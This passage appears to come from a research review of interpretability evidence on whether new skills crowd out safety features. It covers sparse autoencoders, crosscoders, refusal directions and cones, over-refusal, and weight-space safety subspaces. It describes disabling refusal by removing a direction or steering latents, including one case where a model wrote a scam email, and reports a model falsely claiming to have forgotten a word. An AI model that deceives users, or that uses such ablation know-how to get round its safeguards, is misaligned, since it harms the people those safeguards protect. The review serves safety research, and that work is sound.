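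These results make the premise of scarcity more plausible, but the shortage may be of weights for computing new features, even when a layer has plenty of nearly perpendicular directions left. Learning a new skill might then disrupt the computation that produces refusal without turning another feature towards the refusal feature. Refusals would become less reliable, but this wouldn't be crowding out because the refusal feature's capacity would stay the same.

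### Real features are not random

The case against scarcity relies heavily on the assumptions that directions are random and features are independent, and a defender of the premise can challenge both. Features in real text are correlated, so a request for malware is likely to activate many features for code, operating systems and networks together. Training also arranges directions according to what it rewards, so there is no reason to expect their overlaps with refusal to cancel.

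A small departure from randomness can change the result. Suppose 100 features are active at the same strength as refusal, and each has a cosine of −0.01 with it. These overlaps are smaller in size than the typical overlap between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 0.016, but they all have the same sign, so they add up to −1 and cancel the refusal signal completely. In general, the sum of k overlaps grows in proportion to k if they share a sign, but typically only with the square root of k if they are random.

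Correlated features may also share a small part of the layer. If refusal and the 100 active features all lay in a 400-dimensional subspace, random placement within it would give a typical interference of √(100/400), or 0.5, instead of 0.16. Refusal would then have less room than the layer's full width suggests. Vompa notes that language model activations are not spread uniformly through the whole space, although groups of related concepts are closer to uniform within their own subspaces.

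But a departure from randomness can also reduce interference. Garg and colleagues show that two features can have nearly the same direction and still be readable, because a layer can read a feature along a different direction from the one in which it stores it. For example, it could read refusal along a direction perpendicular to what the coding features have in common, though the signal would be weaker. Overlap can even help when features tend to occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose directions can be similar because each makes the other more likely, though this overlap becomes a problem for "Christmas in July".

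But training on harmless data doesn't push a model to learn such arrangements for refusal. People who argue that layers run short of room are therefore right that a wide layer isn't guaranteed to be safe, though the danger would come more from particular features overlapping than from the number of skills.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some architectures may need less superposition. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small networks called experts replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition than dense models, which use every neuron on every token. Superposition lets a dense model reuse neurons that would otherwise be inactive when their features are absent. A model that runs only its active neurons can give more features their own neurons with little extra computation.

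Shi and colleagues did not identify a direct test of the prediction, but two other studies are relevant. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained toy networks to reconstruct 100 features. They compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it stored per dimension, and the mixture-of-experts networks tended to store at most about one. Features in different experts couldn't interfere with one another. The dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, but the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore came from storing fewer features, which is a disadvantage if the model needs the missing ones.

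In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 real language models, both dense and mixture-of-experts. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, from between 1 and 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, whereas probes on dense models usually needed several. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Probes did better on OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion per token, than on a dense OLMo model with seven billion, so total size doesn't explain the result.

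This supports the prediction for neurons inside experts, with two caveats. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Neurons that each respond to one concept are also only indirect evidence of less superposition, because a neuron can respond to several features even when their directions are perpendicular.

More importantly for refusal, every expert adds its output to the same list of activations, and using experts doesn't make that list wider, so features from different experts can still overlap there. Researchers find refusal directions in this shared list, but neither study measured superposition in it. The studies therefore don't show whether a mixture-of-experts model leaves more room for those directions.

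## What sparse autoencoder feature counts can show

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to estimate how many features a real layer stores and how many are active at once. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is only an estimate of a feature, and the number of latents can differ greatly from the number of features.

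### Training an SAE

Researchers first run the language model on a large sample of text and record the activations at one layer. The SAE's encoder then computes a strength for every latent. It measures how far the activations extend along a learned direction, adds a learned constant and applies a ReLU. The decoder has an arrow for each latent. It multiplies each arrow by the latent's strength and adds up the results, plus another constant, to rebuild the original activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used at Anthropic for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training lowers the average of

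|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of latent i and |dᵢ| is the length of its vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using latents, scaled by the constant λ, which trains the SAE to reconstruct each token's activations from only a few of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

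Researchers have to choose the number of latents before training starts because it fixes the size of the encoder and decoder. Templeton and colleagues chose 2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵. In smaller experiments on how to divide computing power between more latents and longer training, they found that the best number of latents grew with the computing budget. The number of latents therefore reflects the researchers' computing budget more than it reflects the model.

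The number of active latents isn't an independent measurement either, because TopK sets it directly and λ indirectly. In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. With 300 active features of equal strength in random directions, the typical interference in a layer of 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.27 of the refusal signal. But a larger λ would have produced fewer active latents and a lower estimate of interference for the same model.

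### The large dictionaries of 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on a later layer of GPT-4. Both groups called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
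| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary had half as many latents as the largest Claude dictionary but more live latents. This doesn't show that GPT-4 had more features, because Gao and colleagues used two methods to keep latents alive. They started the encoder and decoder with matching directions, and they trained dead latents to model whatever the rest of the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. Without these methods, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments.

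Even the largest Claude dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They also looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. More common concepts were more likely to have a latent, and the chance reached 50% for concepts that appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

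If an SAE has no feature for a rare concept, the model may lack one too, or the SAE may have missed it. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they trained the SAE on text similar to the model's own pretraining data. They did not estimate the total number of features, but thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all.

Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and found that autoencoders needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error on larger models. This is weak evidence that larger models store more features. If they do, the extra features would fill the extra width, so larger models would not necessarily be less crowded.

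Both dictionaries describe models several generations old, and the methods have since changed. Later SAEs limit the number of active latents in other ways. BatchTopK, for example, sets the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Shi and colleagues also describe transcoders, which reproduce the computation inside part of a layer, and methods that split a model's weights into components. Researchers still choose a transcoder's dictionary size, so transcoders don't solve the counting problem.

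### Latents for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content

Templeton and colleagues also searched for safety-related latents, mostly by choosing prompts on a topic and inspecting the latents that activated most strongly. They found latents for secrecy, manipulation, sycophantic praise, scam emails and biological weapons, among others.

The researchers tested what a latent does by fixing it at a chosen strength while the model was running. With the sycophantic praise latent at five times its highest observed strength, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". With the scam email latent at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. The researchers also asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do. Claude normally claims to have forgotten the word, but strengthening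 a latent for honesty was enough to make it answer truthfully.

These experiments show that the directions can change behaviour, but at strengths the model may never produce by itself. A more natural test estimated which latents contributed most to the word "cannot" when Claude began to refuse a request for instructions to make methamphetamine. The largest contributor was a general latent for harm, which also responded to text about violence, abuse and credit card theft. This is better evidence of a safety-relevant feature because it concerns an ordinary refusal, but the estimate was a linear approximation for a single prompt.

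Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because the human writing a model trains on includes many stories about liars and flatterers. A model can have a feature for deception without using it to be honest. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so features specific to refusing a user's request were less likely to get their own latents.

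### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary may divide one concept among several latents, which is called splitting. The smallest dictionary trained on Claude had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. If the model has a single San Francisco feature, counting latents in the largest dictionary would count it eleven times. Some of the new latents in larger dictionaries represent concepts that the smaller ones missed, such as a group of latents for earthquakes. The number of live latents can therefore overstate the number of features because of splitting, or understate it because the dictionary is missing concepts.

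Absorption is harder to notice because the latent still appears to work. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that responded to words starting with S, in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The latent did not activate on the word "short", even though the model could spell it. Another latent, for the word "short", activated instead. Its arrow pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction, and it activated strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the main latent usually did. When the researchers removed this part of its arrow, the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling answer.

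The penalty on active latents explains why this happens. Since "short" always starts with S, an SAE can represent both facts with two latents, or build the S direction into the "short" latent and use only one. Both options reconstruct the input equally well, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles to one another. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature could be active only if another was, the latent for the broader feature switched off whenever the narrower feature was present. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

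Safety features are likely to form similar hierarchies, because every request for malware is also a harmful request. An SAE could build the harm direction into a malware latent, and the general harm latent would then not activate on malware requests. If this happened only in an SAE trained after the model had learned to code, researchers comparing it with an earlier SAE might wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognised malware requests as harmful.

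### Different dictionaries from the same model

SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across different starting weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on one layer of the much smaller GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones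 and responded more to things like punctuation and word fragments. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Each SAE divided that part up differently, just as the same flat surface can be described with different pairs of axes. A safety latent that is missing from a second dictionary may therefore have been replaced by a different combination of latents. Pooling latents from several runs reduces this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often, and after brief further training these reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

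### Unexplained activations and near-random dictionaries

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained, up to 35% of the variance for the Claude dictionaries. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstruction, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The omitted part therefore contributes a lot to GPT-4's predictions, and some of it could relate to safety.

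A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may still not contain the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones, whose latent directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The restricted SAEs explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, and an ordinary one explained 85%. Language models could predict from a short description when a latent would be active nearly as well for the restricted SAEs (0.87) as for the ordinary ones (0.90). Single latents detected concepts such as sentiment or programming language with an accuracy of 0.69 in the restricted SAEs and 0.72 in the ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts through latents, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

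A direction held to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position can still turn about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it. These dictionaries are therefore not purely random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance dropped to 58%, so training them does help. But at one setting the frozen version matched the ordinary SAE at detecting concepts, with an accuracy of 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Finding a latent that responds to harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that the model has a feature in that direction.

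### How a rare safety feature can vanish from a dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one per feature. When some features were thousands of times rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

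An SAE neglects rare features because representing them reduces its average error very little. Suppose a model has a feature for requests to make nerve agents, which has strength 1 and is active on one token in 100 million. Giving it a latent would remove a squared error of 1 whenever the feature is active, or 0.00000001 per token on average. The SAE could instead use that latent to split an existing cooking latent into baking and frying. If this removed a squared error of only 0.01 on one token in 10,000, the average reduction would be 0.000001, which is 100 times as large. Training would therefore favour splitting the cooking latent.

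The model itself has not changed, so when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the feature is as strong as ever, and later layers can still use it to produce a refusal. The SAE either leaves the feature's contribution in its reconstruction error or approximates it with other latents, such as ones for toxic chemicals and for requests for instructions. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary could similarly represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

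Differences in SAE training text can create false evidence of crowding out. Suppose researchers train one SAE before a model learns to code and another afterwards, and half of the second SAE's training text is code. Requests for nerve agents then appear half as often. If they were barely frequent enough for the first SAE to learn a latent for them, the second may not learn one, even though the model's own feature is unchanged. Training both SAEs on the same text, with many more harmful requests than ordinary text contains, would reduce this risk.

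### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that depends less on rarely used latents. They add up each latent's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share, pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has a 97% share and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

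In small artificial networks, this measure correlated closely (0.94) with the superposition that the researchers calculated from the weights. It also stopped growing as the dictionary became larger, provided the penalty on active latents was high enough. With a low penalty, it kept growing because the SAE kept splitting features.

In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the measure was highest in one of the early MLPs. About 21,000 latents were active there at some point, but the paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. Either number would mean the layer represents many more effective features than it has neurons. But Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count, because it still changes with the SAE's design.

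Their most relevant comparison for crowding out involves image classifiers. They trained networks of different widths to sort images into two to ten classes, and also to resist small image changes designed to cause mistakes. In wide networks with few classes, the extra training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. In narrow networks or with ten classes, it tended to reduce the number, by up to 60%. This fits the idea that new training displaces more existing features when a network has little spare capacity. It doesn't show which features the networks lost or whether they needed them, and resisting small image changes is very different from learning to write code.

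The measure would also barely change if a model lost a safety feature. If a refusal latent had 0.001% of the total strength in a layer with 5,600 effective features, removing it would lower the count by about 0.2. The count could therefore stay stable despite a serious loss, or fall without any change in refusal. Researchers have to follow particular features through training to test for crowding out.

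### Crosscoders before and after chat training

Two separately trained SAEs are hard to compare because their dictionaries can differ even when they are trained on the same model. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this problem. It is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once, such as a base model and its chat-trained version. For a given input, each latent has a single strength computed from both sets of activations, but it has a separate decoder vector for each model. A latent appears to be new in the chat model if its base-model vector has almost no length, and lost if its chat-model vector has almost no length. Vectors of similar length suggest that both models use the latent.

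Early results seemed to show three clean groups of lost, shared and new latents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that much of this pattern came from the crosscoder's own training. They studied the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified two artefacts, both caused by the charge for active latents:

- **Complete shrinkage:** a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The charge pushes its base arrow to zero, and the feature's contribution there goes into the unexplained remainder.
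- **Latent decoupling:** the base model has the feature, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there with other latents. The latent for the chat model then looks new.

To detect these artefacts, the researchers calculated the scaling factor at which each apparently new latent best explained the base model's activations. For a truly new latent, this factor should be close to zero. They then repeated the calculation separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of those activations and for the part the reconstruction missed, which showed which artefact was responsible. Most of the 3,176 latents that the original type of crosscoder classed as new failed the test. Replacing the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK largely removed both artefacts.

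Several of the new latents that passed were related to safety. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to statements based on stereotypes, and others to false claims by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the new latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

To test whether these latents affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Over the first nine words or word pieces scored in each answer, the half of the latents ranked most chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the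 gap as all of its latents together. A safety feature could therefore change during training without the change appearing in any latent.

These results are better evidence of what chat training adds than of what later training removes. Minder and colleagues left the lost latents mostly unexplored, and the artefacts they identified could also exaggerate losses. If refusal weakened slightly when a model learned new skills, complete shrinkage could reduce refusal's arrow in the later model to zero, making a small loss look total. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs, because they use one strength per latent for both models.

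Later extensions of crosscoders could help with safety latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts them to fine-tuning on narrow topics, where the changes are small. The latents with the strongest effect on behaviour included one labelled a toxic persona and another labelled a safety persona. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different designs and uses a language model to flag latents whose descriptions suggest harmful content, so researchers can examine those first.

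### Following safety latents while a model learns

These studies come close to the measurement needed to test the crowding-out hypothesis, but they compare models at two points and don't add skills one at a time. Minder and colleagues examined models further trained in reasoning or medical knowledge, though they were checking for the same artefacts. Researchers have also used a crosscoder to follow features in a vision model as it learned new tasks.

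A direct test would start with a safety-trained model and teach it one skill after another, saving a checkpoint after each. A comparison model would receive the same amount of further training on skills it already had. Researchers would then train one BatchTopK crosscoder on all the checkpoints, using the same text for each. The text should be in chat format and contain enough harmful requests for the crosscoder to learn latents for rare safety features. Repeating the crosscoder training from several random initializations would show which latents are stable.

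The next step is to choose the safety latents by their effect on the model's behavior. At the first checkpoint, researchers could remove each candidate's contribution and see whether the model refuses less or becomes less honest. A label such as "harm" wouldn't be enough, because even near-random latents easily get sensible descriptions.

At every later checkpoint, the length of a safety latent's arrow would show whether the feature had faded, and its angles to the other arrows would show whether overlap had grown. Researchers can estimate capacity from these lengths and angles and from how strongly each latent is typically active. The estimate is only useful for comparisons within one dictionary, because a larger dictionary would give lower capacities for the same model. Researchers should also measure interference on harmful requests.

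If a safety latent disappeared, Minder and colleagues' test could show whether its direction was still present in the activations. Training a new probe at each checkpoint would help catch features the crosscoder had missed. Finally, researchers would remove the interference from the new skills' latents, or restore the safety latent's earlier strength, and check whether refusals returned. Removing interference is the more specific test of crowding out, because strengthening a refusal signal could increase refusals even if the signal had never lost capacity.

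## How many directions safety behaviour uses, and whether they are its own

The more directions a safety behaviour uses, the more room it needs. If refusal relies on a single direction, it takes up very little of a layer, but it has no backup if another feature comes to overlap with that direction. A behaviour that uses several directions may still work when one of them is disrupted. Training in other skills could also change these directions if those skills use them too.

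### One direction that largely governs refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction that largely governs whether the model refuses. Adding this direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful requests.

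Most other abilities hardly depended on this direction. Without it, Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% on school maths problems, compared with 91.2% normally. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where Llama 3 70B dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because TruthfulQA asks about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

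If refusal used only one direction, it would need at most one of a layer's 4,096 dimensions, or about 0.02%. But the researchers selected the most effective direction they could find, which doesn't rule out others. They also wrote that the direction's meaning remains unclear, and that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. It could also be a mixture of several features that are usually active together.

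### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues later found more directions with a different method in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal but barely affect answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them.

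All the tested models had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, although directions from the larger cones worked less reliably. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest that wider layers have room for more distinct refusal directions. The 14-billion-parameter model's layers have 5,120 dimensions, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This explanation would fit the premise that room is scarce in narrow models, but the models also differ in other ways.

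Perpendicular refusal directions were not necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues changed the activations along one direction, the activations in later layers also changed along the other, because the layers in between process the two together. Capacity is therefore limited as a measure, since two perpendicular features don't reduce each other's capacity within a layer, but one can still affect the other in later layers.

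The researchers then searched for directions that had almost no effect on one another in any layer. They found several, each with a weaker effect on refusal than the ones found before it, so refusal seems to involve more than one mechanism. Such a search can also find directions that change a model's behaviour when researchers intervene on them but play no part in its ordinary operation. The researchers found that specially constructed prompts could make one of the independent directions less active, so the input does at least affect it.

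### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, incomplete questions, requests that need abilities the model lacks, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete questions or requests beyond the model's abilities.

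Strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal, with some directions leading to moral judgements, for example, and others to short expressions of confusion. In SAEs, the different types of refusal shared a small core of latents and each type also had some of its own, which may explain this pattern.

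A cosine of 0.5 is a large overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If all 11 directions had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, 55% of their total squared length would lie along a single shared direction. Counting each type of refusal separately would therefore overstate how much of the space refusal uses. Even 11 perpendicular directions would use only 0.3% of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional layer.

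Mistaken refusals seem to be more closely tied to the task than refusals of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis. The model sometimes refused harmless tasks because of the text it was given, such as when asked for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction, while the directions for mistaken refusals varied from task to task and spanned more dimensions. At layer 17, the average of the mistaken-refusal directions had a cosine of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests.

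Maskey and colleagues also measured how clearly the activations formed groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by task scored up to 0.45, while grouping by whether the model refused scored at most 0.17 within a task. This suggests that each new task could bring its own mistaken refusals. A drop in mistaken refusals after further training may therefore reflect a change in how the model represents a task, even if the main refusal direction is unaffected. But the evidence comes from one model, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. A probe could already distinguish the two types of refusal at the first layer, so differences in wording may explain part of the result.

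### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

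*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things by giving a model a harmless request, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it made the model refuse the same request when no question followed. The paper also reports that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do.

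A direction estimated at the last token of a request may partly reflect how requests end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimated harm directions for models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the last token of the instruction explained how far the activations extended along the harm direction. Among the instructions used to estimate these directions, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The question test by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence than a direction's position alone, because it shows an effect on the model's judgement of harm.

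The overlap between the two directions also varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions overlapped heavily at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and were nearly perpendicular by layer 27. They report the same general structure in five model families. Estimates of how much room refusal has could therefore differ greatly between layers.

A model may need many features to recognise different types of harm but only a few directions to turn that recognition into a refusal. If new skills crowded out a feature for one type of harm, the model might answer requests of that type while still refusing other harmful requests. Refusal can also weaken while the model still recognises harm. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal judgement of harmfulness barely changed.

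### Training a model to use several refusal directions

Ordinary chat models have some redundancy, but it doesn't protect them well. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) point out that losing a single direction can disable refusal even in models that have several. They developed a training method to make the directions work as substitutes for one another. In each round, they identify a direction that controls refusal, then train the model to refuse harmful requests without using that direction or any found earlier. On harmless requests, they train it to keep its answers close to the original model's.

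They ran up to ten rounds on five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the models and six types of jailbreak, the harmful compliance rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Average accuracy on six general tests fell only from 63.4% to 62.9%. The average share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the models answered fell more, from 92.4% to 79.6%. The size of this drop varied a lot between models. Llama 2 7B fell from 72% to 46%, while Qwen 2.5 14B improved slightly.

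In Llama 3 8B, three of the ten directions each made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests when strengthened. The first five directions were active on harmful requests, and no jailbreak suppressed all five at once. The last five were hardly active at all. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests when it couldn't use any of the ten. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught it to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss. Counting directions may therefore underestimate how much of a network contributes to refusal.

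These results are evidence against a severe shortage of room. If an eight-billion-parameter model had no room left, adding several refusal directions should have damaged its other abilities more than it did. But general tests could miss the loss of rare features, and Coalson and Hong didn't teach the models new skills afterwards. Spare refusal directions should make crowding out less harmful, since new features would have to interfere with several directions at once, but this hasn't been tested.

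### Directions for truth and honesty

Arditi and colleagues note that earlier researchers, including Marks and Tegmark, had represented truth and other features as directions. Du and colleagues found that post-training barely changes the truth direction, and that a truth direction from the base model could still steer the post-trained model. They found that a refusal direction carried over less well.

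A model can represent the truth accurately and still lie. Honesty also requires the truth feature to affect what the model says, just as safety requires recognising harm to lead to refusal. The honesty latent in Claude 3 Sonnet may provide this connection. In one experiment, it made the model stop pretending to have forgotten a word. This shows that a direction can affect honesty, but not how many directions contribute or whether the same one matters when a model has a reason to mislead someone.

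The evidence is weakest where researchers assume that a direction found in one setting also works in another. For example, a truth direction estimated from simple factual statements might not separate honest from deceptive answers in a business negotiation. Testing the direction before and after post-training doesn't check whether it works in new situations. To study crowding out, researchers would need to test it both across post-training and across situations, using statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, as in the MASK benchmark.

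The TruthfulQA results are weak evidence on whether refusal and honesty share directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing their optimised refusal directions affected TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than removing directions estimated with Arditi and colleagues' method. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1%, compared with 52.8% after the original type of direction was removed and 56.7% after the optimised one was removed. So part of the original effect probably came from other features mixed into the refusal direction. The remaining effect could reflect honesty, factual knowledge or a willingness to discuss misinformation.

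### Testing for a safety subspace in the weights

All these directions describe a model's activations, but training changes its weights. If some directions in the weights served only safety, developers could protect safety behaviour by blocking later changes along them. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such directions exist in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

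The candidate safety subspaces came from two types of weight update (the difference between a model's weights before and after training). One was the difference between the base model and the developer's post-trained version, and the other came from fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers. The update to each weight matrix was split into separate directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounted for. The highest-ranked directions formed the candidate subspace, which ranged in size from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

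If U is a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, perpendicular to one another and each of length 1, a later update Δ splits into two parts:

Δ = UUᵀΔ + (I − UUᵀ)Δ

The researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 maths examples or 4,000 harmful answers, split each update into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and kept only the part inside. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained more of the harmful update than of the maths update, and keeping only the inside part of the maths update should have preserved little of the improvement in maths.

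The experiment had two controls. One replaced the highest-ranked directions with randomly chosen ones from the same safety update. The other used directions from a random matrix. They were needed because any subspace containing half of the directions will keep a large part of an update by chance.

The share of the update's squared size that lay inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions. This share was about the same for the maths and harmful updates, and about the same as in the controls. But the candidate subspaces affected behaviour more than the controls did. The table shows results for subspaces built from the developers' post-training, each with half of the directions. Harmfulness is the average score, from 1 to 5, that a judge model gave to answers to harmful requests. The random half comes from a random matrix.

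| Model | Maths accuracy before and after the full update | Maths accuracy with candidate half / random half | Harmfulness before and after the full update | Harmfulness with candidate half / random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% / 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% / 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% / 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.48 |
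| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% / 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.34 |
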